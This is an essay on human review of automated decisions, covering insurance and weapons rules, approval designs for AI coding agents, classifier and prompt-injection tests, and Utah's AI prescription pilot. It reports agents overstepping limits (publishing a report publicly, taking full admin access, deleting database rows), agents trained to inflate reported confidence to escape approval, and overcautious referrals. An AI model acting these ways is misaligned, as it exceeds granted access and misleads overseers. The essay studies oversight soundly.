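Several American laws allow a machine to approve a request but allow only a person to refuse it. Health insurance is the main example, partly because a wrongful denial can leave a sick patient without treatment, while a wrongful approval mostly costs the insurer money. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans within Medicare, require a doctor or another professional with relevant expertise to review a request before the plan denies it as medically unnecessary.

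Some states have added rules about AI in health insurance. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or other qualified professional may make that judgment, after considering the patient's medical history and circumstances and the recommendation of the patient's own doctor. Texas's Senate Bill 815, in force since September 2025, bars the companies that review claims from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. In Arizona, since July 2026, an insurer's medical director must review each medical-necessity denial individually, exercise independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. State insurance laws do not apply to self-funded employer plans, which cover most Americans insured through work.

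These rules specify what the reviewer must do, so they are stricter for our clerk than a rule that requires only a signature. The doctors at Cigna who reportedly signed denials in 1.2 seconds without opening a file could not have considered anyone's medical history. An inspector can check the log to see whether a doctor opened the file and for how long, but not whether the doctor thought about it. A real review also costs money, which gives insurers a reason to pay small claims, as Cigna reportedly used to do, when they might otherwise deny them.

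In 2026, California applied a similar idea to employment with a law against firing decisions made by AI alone. "Alone" raises the same problem as "solely" in the GDPR, because a manager who signs every dismissal the software recommends has taken part, at least formally. Senate Bill 7, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have required more. If an employer relied mainly on the software's output, a human reviewer would have had to gather and consider other relevant information, such as a sick note that explains a week of low productivity.

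The invented bank's cheapest policy is to block payments in its 90% group automatically, which conflicts with the rules on refusals. Suppose a law required an analyst to approve each of these 50 blocks. If the bank used the analyst who catches 80% of frauds, fees and released frauds would cost it $2,000, while letting through almost all of the 5 genuine customers' payments would save it only about $95. An analyst who approved every block without looking would cost the bank only $200 in fees, so the bank has a financial reason to prefer a nominal review.

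The real review would be worthwhile in this group only if a wrongful block did about $421 of harm instead of $20. That much harm is implausible for an ordinary card payment, but $421 is a low estimate of the harm to a cancer patient whose insurer wrongly refuses a scan. A requirement to review refusals therefore makes sense where a wrongful refusal does great harm and most of it falls on someone other than the organisation that decides.

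A rule that covers only refusals also assumes that approving one person doesn't harm another. If a hospital has ten intensive care beds and software fills nine of them, a doctor must choose among the remaining patients for the last bed. The software has in effect refused them those nine beds, even though it only approved people. The same happens when software picks 20 job applicants for interview from 500. In such cases, the rule needs to treat the whole selection as the decision.

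### Human judgment over force

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the main American policy on how much a weapon may do by itself. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The January 2023 version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

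The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. A commander may exercise judgment earlier, by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate the weapon. The weapon must then keep to the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or seek further input from an operator. The directive also calls for realistic testing, training, and controls that trained operators can easily understand.

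Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development begins and again before the military fields them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks. The best argument for a flexible word like "appropriate" is that a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a salvo of missiles, and people could die if someone had to approve every shot. But the word gives outsiders no fixed standard for deciding whether a commander exercised enough judgment.

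A weapons operator might, like the clerk, approve 99 of every 100 targets that software suggests. Because the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, the directive classes it as semi-autonomous and normally exempts it from the senior review. If the software selected the targets itself, the review would normally apply. A developer can therefore avoid the review by adding an operator who rarely rejects a target. The general duty to allow appropriate judgment still applies, but senior officials might never examine whether the operator has the time and information to exercise it. A better test would measure how often operators catch planted false targets at combat speed.

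The directive is department policy, not a statute, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress. Anyone who relies on the 2023 wording should check that it is still current.

### Review before the decision or appeal afterwards

When a decision causes immediate and permanent harm, as a missile strike does, an appeal comes too late, so any human judgment has to come before the decision is carried out. The same applies, though less absolutely, when an insurer refuses to cover an urgent operation. Review beforehand also protects people who would never appeal because they are ill, don't know their rights or don't have the time.

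Some people would add that anyone facing a serious decision is owed another person's judgment, even if a machine is more accurate. A person can recognise circumstances that nobody thought to record, and can answer for the decision. This view is reasonable, but our clerk may not provide that judgment, because a two-second glance at an application involves little of it.

The case for appeals is that they direct attention to the people most likely to have been wronged, who often have information that the system lacked. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applicants, 300 of them wrongly. If one in five of those 300 appeal, and one in 20 of the others, the lender receives 545 appeals. Suppose that the applicants' new information lets the reviewer correct 80% of the 60 wrongful refusals among them.

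| Arrangement | Cases a person reads | Wrongful refusals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk who catches 5% of them, before the decision | 10,000 | 15 |
| Clerk who catches 60% of them, before the decision | 10,000 | **180** |
| Appeal afterwards | 545 | 48 |

Here, 20% of wronged people appeal and 80% of their appeals succeed, so appeals correct 16% of the mistakes. Review beforehand corrects more only if the clerk catches more than 16%. Appeals also take less work. The clerk needs 500 hours at three minutes per case, while the appeal reviewer could spend half an hour on each case and finish in about 273 hours.

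The comparison depends heavily on the appeal rate. If only 5% of wronged applicants appealed, the rate at which Cigna expected its denials to be appealed, appeals would correct 12 mistakes, fewer than even the weak clerk would. A legislator who prefers appeals therefore has to make them easy, with a clear explanation, a simple form and enough time. The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling helps applicants get the explanation.

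Appeals work better if the decision doesn't take effect until a person has heard them. A welfare office could keep paying a benefit while the claimant contests a decision to stop it. Some people would appeal only to gain time, and the office might never recover the money, but a family with a good case would not lose its home while waiting for a hearing.

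## Which actions of AI agents need approval

A loan refusal is a single decision, so a lender can have a clerk review it before it takes effect. An AI agent may take hundreds of actions to finish one task, and approving them all might take a person longer than doing the task by hand. Anyone who deploys an agent therefore has to choose which actions need a person's approval.

### Many linked actions and no ready probability

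The invented bank's model estimates the probability that each payment is fraudulent, and the bank can check these estimates against past payments. An agent's actions rarely come with such an estimate. When a coding agent proposes to delete a folder, nobody has records of thousands of similar deletions and their outcomes. The harm also depends on what the folder contains and whether a copy exists.

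The same command can be safe in one place and harmful in another. Anthropic's article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) notes that sending code to a team's private repository may be routine, while sending it to a public one may be a leak. In one case at Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control.

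An agent's actions also affect one another. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that misreads a failing test, edits the wrong file, and then bases its next diagnosis on the misleading output of that edit. Actions that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. For example, an agent that needs to read a confidential report for one part of a task and post to a website for another could publish the report's contents.

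Even a very low error rate adds up over a long task. If each action is safe with probability 99.9%, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in a run of *n* actions is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each of an agent's actions independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 10% in a run of 100 actions, 39% in 500 and 63% in 1,000. To keep that chance below 1% in a run of 500, the rate of harmful actions would have to be no more than about 1 in 50,000. An error budget for agents should therefore apply to the whole run as well as to each action.

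Errors are unlikely to be independent, though. If harmful actions came in groups of five, a run of 500 actions would still contain an average of 0.5 harmful ones, but only about 10% of runs would contain any. Each of those runs would do more damage, so a supervisor would prevent more harm by noticing the first error.

### Five ways to arrange approval

In the simplest design, a person approves every action. This suits a short task in which each step matters, such as moving money between a few accounts. A longer task might need 500 approvals, which would take 83 minutes at ten seconds each, and a person who approves hundreds of harmless commands in a row is likely to stop reading them.

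A second design sets approval rules by category of action. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without approval but by default needs it to edit files, run commands or fetch web pages. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval of a command can be permanent for a project. This removes many prompts, but a single category may include both safe and harmful actions. Users also widen the categories. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules that were almost as broad in practice.

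A classifier can judge each action in context. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a separate classifier checks proposed actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. According to Anthropic, actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, skip this check. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent cannot make progress, the user has to approve actions manually again. The classifier doesn't get tired, but it misses the same kinds of harmful action for every customer, and each harmless action it blocks delays someone's work.

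The agent can also decide when to ask a person, much as Horvitz's email assistant chose between acting, asking and doing nothing. Its questions can be more useful than a standard prompt because they can refer to the goal it is working on, but it will not ask when it is wrong but confident.

The fifth design confines the agent so that its mistakes do little damage. An organisation can give it a copy of a database, keep backups, block its internet access, or let it draft emails but not send them. A person then reviews the finished work once. Confinement protects against errors that nobody foresaw, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a dangerous command. But much useful work eventually has to leave the confined space. Backups also don't help if the agent leaks data rather than deleting it.

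These designs work best in combination, which is also the approach of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). This is guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which published the first version in January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It first limits what the agent can reach, and then places human checkpoints before consequential steps. IMDA lists four kinds:

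- actions with high stakes, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision;
- irreversible actions, such as permanent deletions, payments and messages;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- actions for which the user has asked to give approval, such as purchases above a certain amount.

IMDA advises organisations to keep approval requests short and make the risk clear. If the approver is unreachable, the system should refuse the action. IMDA also prefers limits that software enforces to instructions in the agent's prompt. An agent told not to use a payment tool may still use it if it has access.

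In one of the framework's case studies, the business software company Dayos sorted its internal IT requests in advance by scoring each type on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

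Dayos gives no error rates, so the case shows that the scheme is workable but not that it is safe. The company also counts access requests as fully reversible, which is questionable. If the agent gives the wrong person access to a file, withdrawing the permission does not delete any copy that person has made.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people used Claude Code and other agents built on the company's models. At that time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could choose to approve all actions automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 did it in over 40%.

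Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops or the user stops it. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. In the terms used for the bank, these users moved from being in the loop to being on the loop.

The evidence for active watching is fairly weak. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the same users give agents more freedom without intervening much more often. They may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was to stop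 a dangerous action, so the interruption rate is a poor measure of how many dangerous actions people would catch.

The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that it can recognize to some extent when it is uncertain, although Anthropic acknowledges that it may stop at the wrong moments. Most of its stops had little to do with safety. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of them and asked for approval or confirmation before acting in 11%.

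Anthropic could see only individual actions of agents that other companies had built on its models. In a sample of 998,481 actions, 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a run of 500 actions would contain four irreversible ones on average. A person could spend three minutes on each of the four and finish in 12 minutes, while glancing at all 500 would take 83 minutes. However, almost half of the sampled actions came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version of their work. By contrast, an agent that answers customers' emails takes an irreversible action every time it sends a reply.

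People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. These figures are probably too high, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

### A planted command and 1,053 testers

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but this doesn't prove that they are careless. Anthropic used a planted error to test how many dangerous commands people catch. It reported the results in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default for individual customers and small teams.

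A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The classifier would have blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%.

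Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | **937** |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | **143** | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. At that rate, having a person review everything the classifier allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, a small gain for a prompt before every action. Testers also refused about 17% of the planted commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change.

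These rates make a large difference over a long run. Suppose each of an agent's actions has a 99.9% chance of being safe. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the harmful ones lowers the chance of any harm in 500 actions from 39% to 35%, while a classifier that catches 89% lowers it to about 5%.

The experiment could understate how well people review commands. The testers worked in a test environment where a destructive command threatened none of their own files, whereas a developer who sees a command that would delete her company's database has more reason to stop. The decline over a session may also partly reflect differences between people who saw the command early and those who saw it late. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that these objections are unlikely to reverse the result for commands of this kind.

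A more serious omission is that Anthropic does not report the classifier's false alarm rate, or how often it would have blocked the harmless commands in the study. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, saw at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, but this does not show how many of the blocks were mistakes.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It found serious harm from actions the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

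This comparison is weaker than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they gave the agent. The analysis covered only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, from customers who had agreed to share their data. If that system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, serious harm would have affected 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automatic ones, reversing the order seen among flagged sessions. Anthropic doesn't report the share flagged in each mode.

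Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. Those attempts repeated 72 scenarios ten times each, so the models could still be vulnerable in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

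The programmer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts but notes that 11% of the planted commands would still have gone through. He asks for more independent confirmation and prefers to deny agents access to data and tools that could cause harm. Later that month, his *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) reported that an outside researcher had found failures in the system. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

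### When a supervisor should take control back

Approval rules deal with one action at a time, but a supervisor can also take over the whole task. Yan and colleagues study when this is worthwhile if errors come in clusters. They use a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each error temporarily raises the rate of further errors. In a simple version, the expected number of errors per hour is

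*μ* + Σ *α* × 2^(−age/*h*)

Here *μ* is the normal rate, *α* is the amount each error initially adds to it, and *h* is the time that addition takes to halve. Suppose the normal rate is one error an hour, each error adds two, and the addition halves every 15 minutes. After three errors in quick succession the rate is seven an hour, and after an hour without errors it falls to about 1.4.

If an error costs $20, and a person who prevents all errors costs $60 an hour more than the agent, taking over pays when the error rate is above three an hour. The person should take control during the cluster and hand it back about 24 minutes after the last error. Each handover takes time, so the person should wait for a somewhat higher rate before taking over and a somewhat lower one before handing back. Preventing an error also prevents those that would have followed it, which is a reason to step in earlier.

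Yan and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to decide when an agent or a person should control a task. It did better than leaving either in charge throughout. When the task began under the agent's control, the person's share of the time rose from 0.9% to 73.6% as the tendency of errors to cluster increased from 50% to 150% of its standard value. That share fell from 76.0% to 13.7% as the person's fixed cost rose from 75% to 125% of its standard value.

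Knowing about earlier errors also improved predictions of later ones in two collections of real agent records. This supports the idea that errors cluster, but the evidence is limited. One test covered only 52 errors in 78 sessions, and the researchers call their labels provisional. Errors may also cluster because some tasks are harder than others, without one error causing the next. In that case, a supervisor would still have reason to take over a hard task, but catching one error would do less to prevent others.

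The simulation assumes that the supervisor sees each error promptly, but a silent error, such as a wrong figure in a report, may be followed by others before anyone notices. The method is also not an emergency stop, because the policy controls only how likely a handover is at each moment. Yan and colleagues regard permissions and separate environments as the first line of defence, and this kind of supervision as a way to address the risks that remain.

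### Why rewarding confidence can make it dishonest

A supervisor could instead let the agent act whenever it reports enough confidence. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, show why this can fail if the agent's training rewards it for acting without approval. Suppose an action's true chance of success is *p*, and the agent needs to report at least *t* to go ahead. Training penalises inaccurate confidence with the Brier score, multiplied by a weight *c*, and gives a reward *a* for acting alone. If *p* is below *t*, the agent does better by reporting *t* than by reporting the truth whenever

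*a* > *c* × (*t* − *p*)²

With a *c* of 1, an *a* of 0.04 and a threshold of 90%, this holds for every action with a true chance of success between 70% and 90%. The agent will report 90% for all of them, and the supervisor will see only the actions below 70%. Training reinforces whichever reports earn the most reward, so the agent can learn to do this without intending to deceive.

A supervisor who knows the size of the reward can sometimes correct for it by raising the threshold. To allow exactly the actions with at least a 70% chance of success, the supervisor can set the threshold at 90%. But requiring a true chance of at least 90% would take a threshold of 110%, which is impossible. The supervisor could enforce that requirement only if the reward for acting alone fell to 0.01 or less.

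Checking an agent's reported confidence against its record is slow because it takes many actions. By one formula, about 600 actions with known outcomes are enough to detect confidence that is ten percentage points too high, with at most a 5% chance each of a false alarm and a miss. Detecting a five-point exaggeration takes about 2,400. Confidence that is accurate on average can also hide differences in risk. Suppose half of an agent's actions have a 99% chance of success and half have an 81% chance, and it reports 90% for all of them. The agent is perfectly calibrated and every action passes a 90% threshold, but its reports don't show which actions are riskier.

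Lovén and colleagues prove that an agent cannot always choose the most useful action, report its confidence honestly and act without approval if its confidence in some of its best actions is below the level required to act alone. Their experiments with open models supported the prediction that agents would exaggerate their confidence, but the theory doesn't show how strongly any commercial agent's training rewards acting alone.

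They suggest two remedies. One is to set the agent's limits in advance, enforce them, and pass everything outside them to someone competent. The other is to have a separate critic, which gains nothing from the agent's autonomy, report the confidence. The critic needs the same information as the agent, and even small errors near the threshold will let some risky actions through. A classifier like the one in auto mode resembles this critic, but it could develop the same fault if its developer rewarded it for interrupting users less often.

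### Reversibility, reach and authority before confidence

Since confidence is hard to verify, an organisation should use it only for actions that have passed three other checks.

1. Can someone undo the action's effects before they do harm? If not, the organisation should try to make the action reversible, for example with a backup, a delay or a draft. If it remains irreversible, a person should approve it, unless the possible loss is small and the organisation has set a limit on it in advance.
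2. How far does the action reach? A mistake in the agent's own workspace affects one task, while the same mistake in a shared system may affect every customer. Actions with wide reach need a person's approval even if someone could reverse them later.
3. Has someone with the right to authorise the action done so? A request to read billing records doesn't authorise the agent to change them, and an agent should never have wider permissions than the person it works for. If authority is missing, the system should block the action until someone who has that authority grants it.
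4. How likely is the action to be right? For the actions that remain, the organisation can compare the expected costs of acting and asking, using a confidence estimate from something other than the agent itself.

Suppose the invented bank gives an agent the job of handling suspected fraud.

| Proposed action | Can the bank undo it? | Reach | Authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a customer's recent payments | Nothing changes | One customer | Yes | Act and keep a record |
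| Freeze a card for an hour | Yes | One customer | Yes | Use the fraud probability, with an analyst for the review band |
| Refund a customer | Often not, once the money is spent | One customer | Up to $200 | Use confidence up to $200; a person approves more |
| Email a fraud warning to all customers | No | Every customer | Yes | A person approves |
| Change the bank's blocking threshold | Yes, but not its effects on past payments | Every customer | No | Block |

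The limits also have to cover the whole run, because many small actions can add up to a large one. If an agent made 100 refunds of $150, each would be within its authority, but together they would cost $15,000. Terminal 3, another company in the Singapore framework, sets a ceiling on its payroll agent's total bank transfer before each monthly run. Hardware outside the agent enforces the ceiling, so the agent cannot exceed it even when it makes a mistake with high confidence.

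## Extending and withdrawing autonomy in steps

An organisation can change the limits on a model or an agent over time. It can start with people making every decision, hand over a small share once the evidence supports it, and take that share back if the system gets worse.

### From silent running to a wider share

| Step | Who decides | Evidence for going on | Signal for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
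| Silent running | People, who do not see the score | On local cases, the probabilities are right near the threshold and the planned rule would have cost less than current practice | Scores arrive late, or are wrong near the threshold |
| Advice | People, who see the score | Reviewers' error rates with the score, from a trial | Reviewers do worse with the score than without it |
| Clearest cases | The system in one narrow range, people elsewhere | Errors in audited decisions stay within the error budget, over enough cases | Errors pass a limit set in advance, or one does grave harm |
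| Wider share | The system in more ranges | The same, separately for each new range | The same, with a return to the last range that passed |

In silent running, the bank's model would score every payment while staff decided as before. The bank would learn how the model performs on its own customers before the model could affect them. It would still need to let through a random sample of the payments it normally blocks, because it can only observe the outcomes of payments that go through (the selective labels problem).

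The advice step is optional. If a bank's analyst does worse with the score, as in the invented test, the bank should go straight to routing. The advice step also produces weak evidence for the next step unless reviewers record their own decisions before they see the model's.

When the system starts to decide alone, the bank can limit the damage from a fault by automating decisions only for a narrow range of scores or only for a random 5% of customers. With the random 5%, the bank can also compare those customers with the rest to see what would have happened without the automated rule.

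Every later extension of autonomy needs new evidence because the added cases are harder. A clean record on payments with a 0.2% probability of fraud is not evidence that the system will handle payments with a 5% probability well.

### How many cases show that errors are rare

Suppose a system's true error rate is *e* and its errors are independent. The chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

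(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *e*) ≈ −3. When *e* is small, ln(1 − *e*) is very close to −*e*, so

*e* ≈ 3/*n*

With 250 cases and no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. An organisation needs 6,000 cases without an error to support the 0.05% error budget from the earlier example, and more if it finds any errors.

| Errors found | 95% upper bound | Cases needed for a budget of 0.05% |
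|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 6,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 9,500 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 12,600 |

A good system can easily fail the 6,000-case test. If its true error rate is 0.01%, a fifth of the budget, it has only a 55% chance of handling 6,000 cases without an error. The same system has an 87% chance of making no more than two errors in 12,600 cases. The organisation should choose one of these tests before it starts. If it begins with 6,000 cases and adds more whenever an error appears, it gives a bad system several chances to pass.

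Someone also has to check each case. At three minutes each, 6,000 cases take 300 hours. If the checker notices only 80% of errors, they must check 7,500 cases without finding an error to support the same limit on the error rate.

The bank's lowest group could never pass such a test, because 0.2% of its payments are fraudulent. The bank lets these payments through based on cost alone. The 3/*n* rule is for decisions where the organisation has promised to keep errors below a certain rate.

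### Testing on the cases to come

The rule also assumes that the tested cases are a random sample of those the system will decide. If only 60 of the 6,000 cases concern children, a record with no errors puts an upper limit of about 5% on the error rate for children. The bank can learn little about the Christmas shopping season from 6,000 cases in one quiet month. Cases that share a cause, such as payments at one hacked shop, also provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases.

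A well-known failure of this kind involved a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, sold the model, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before anyone outside the company had published a large test. Andrew Wong and colleagues published one in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021, using 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended.

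For every 1,000 hospital stays, the model would flag about 181, only 22 of which involved sepsis, and miss 44 of the 66 stays with sepsis (67%). Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Moving the threshold could not have fixed this, because a lower one would have caught more sepsis but also raised more alerts, and about seven in eight were already false.

Epic objected that the researchers had left out the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. If so, hospitals still needed to test the supplier's recommended thresholds locally, and each could have measured its own alert rate and missed cases by first running the model without showing staff its alerts. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had changed the model's inputs and its definition of when sepsis begins, so the 2021 results apply to an older version. STAT also reported that Epic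 now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In October 2025 Utah agreed to waive some of its rules so that an AI system made by Doctronic could renew prescriptions. The service opened in January 2026. Patients prove their identity, photograph the pill bottle and answer a chatbot's questions about symptoms, side effects and other drugs. The system then approves another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply or passes the request to a doctor.

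The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of doctor review for prescription renewals. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards. From then on, doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month. The state later tightened the first phase. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, that phase now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medications, and the office must still approve the move to the second phase.

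The system is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and the company also excluded injectable drugs. The list of about 190 permitted drugs still included antidepressants and blood thinners. The state has since removed from the list butalbital, an ingredient in some headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

If all 250 renewals in a group were right, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2%, or 120 in every 10,000. Another 1,000 correct renewals would lower it to 0.24%. These bounds may not hold for every drug in a group. The agreement's drug list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban and rivaroxaban, two powerful blood thinners. If the review groups follow those classes, 250 renewals that are mostly for aspirin would be poor evidence of the error rate for the other two.

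Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. If we count the remaining 3% as errors, a group of 250 would contain about 8, and the upper bound on the error rate would be about 6%.

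The 97% agreement rate is probably too high. The second doctor saw only the cases where the first had objected, so a second opinion could raise the rate but not lower it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has begun an independent review. The reviewers also judged each case on the information the chatbot had gathered, so they could easily miss a condition it had failed to ask about. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, which would give the reviewers information that didn't come from the chatbot.

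Doctronic's application cited a study, co-written by its founders, in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 cases. Those cases were urgent-care visits, and planning treatment for them is a different task from renewing a long-term prescription.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works (TechTarget, *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). The state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good defence of the first phase, but the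 board's objection applies mainly to the later phases.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had planned to measure most benefits later.

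Another weakness is that the agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but no passing scores. The office says that pilots ordinarily must reach a numeric agreement rate and cannot advance if they miss a benchmark. Outsiders could check this if the number were published. A company could also improve one of the listed measures, the share of requests the system approves, by approving more doubtful cases.

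After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase. Its first year ended in October 2026, and it could continue beyond that only with a new decision from the office. The state kept the programme after the board protested, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more health pilots that Utah has approved. In one, Nolla Health prescribes creams and gels for acne. A doctor reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions beforehand and the next 400 patients' within a week, then at least 10% each month. If the reviews found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 3% after the first 100 patients and 0.6% after all 500. Weaker evidence is easier to accept here because the likely side effects are redness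 and peeling. Nolla also met with the licensing board before approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

### New versions and change-control plans

In Utah, doctors judged that the system had been overly cautious in 31% of the cases it referred to them. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That may help patients, but the 91% agreement rate would no longer apply, because the system would be approving cases it used to refer.

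A new version can correct old mistakes and introduce others, so the old version's clean record does not automatically apply to it. The organisation can save some work by testing the new version on cases where checkers have already confirmed the old version's answers. If the two versions agree on 5,940 of 6,000 such cases, checkers need to examine only the other 60. This works if the developer did not use those cases to build the new version and the cases still resemble current ones. A new population, such as patients in another state, requires new cases. An organisation that rents a model from a supplier should also make sure the supplier can't replace it without notice.

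TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep" in Utah's pilot. Once people have accepted a system, its supplier may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it received at first.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise planned changes to a medical device in advance. Under a law passed in 2022, a company can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with its device. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the agency asks for three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol.

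For example, the maker of an eye-screening system might plan to make it work with a new camera. The company's protocol could require the updated model to reach a sensitivity of at least 85% on images not used in training. If the model fell short, the company would not release it. Using the system to look for a different disease would change its purpose, so the company would have to apply again.

Such a plan sets the pass mark before anyone knows the result. It can still fail if the company keeps testing new versions on the same images. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and ten such versions each take an independent test, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The plan also covers only changes the company makes, not changes in its patients.

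State and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements for a pilot and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Changes to the pilot system's scope therefore depend on the agreement with the state.

### Watching a system that decides alone

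Once people stop seeing every case, a random audit of automated decisions is the main way to measure the error rate. A purely random sample may contain few of the rare or dangerous cases, so the organisation should sample those more heavily and adjust for this when it calculates the overall rate.

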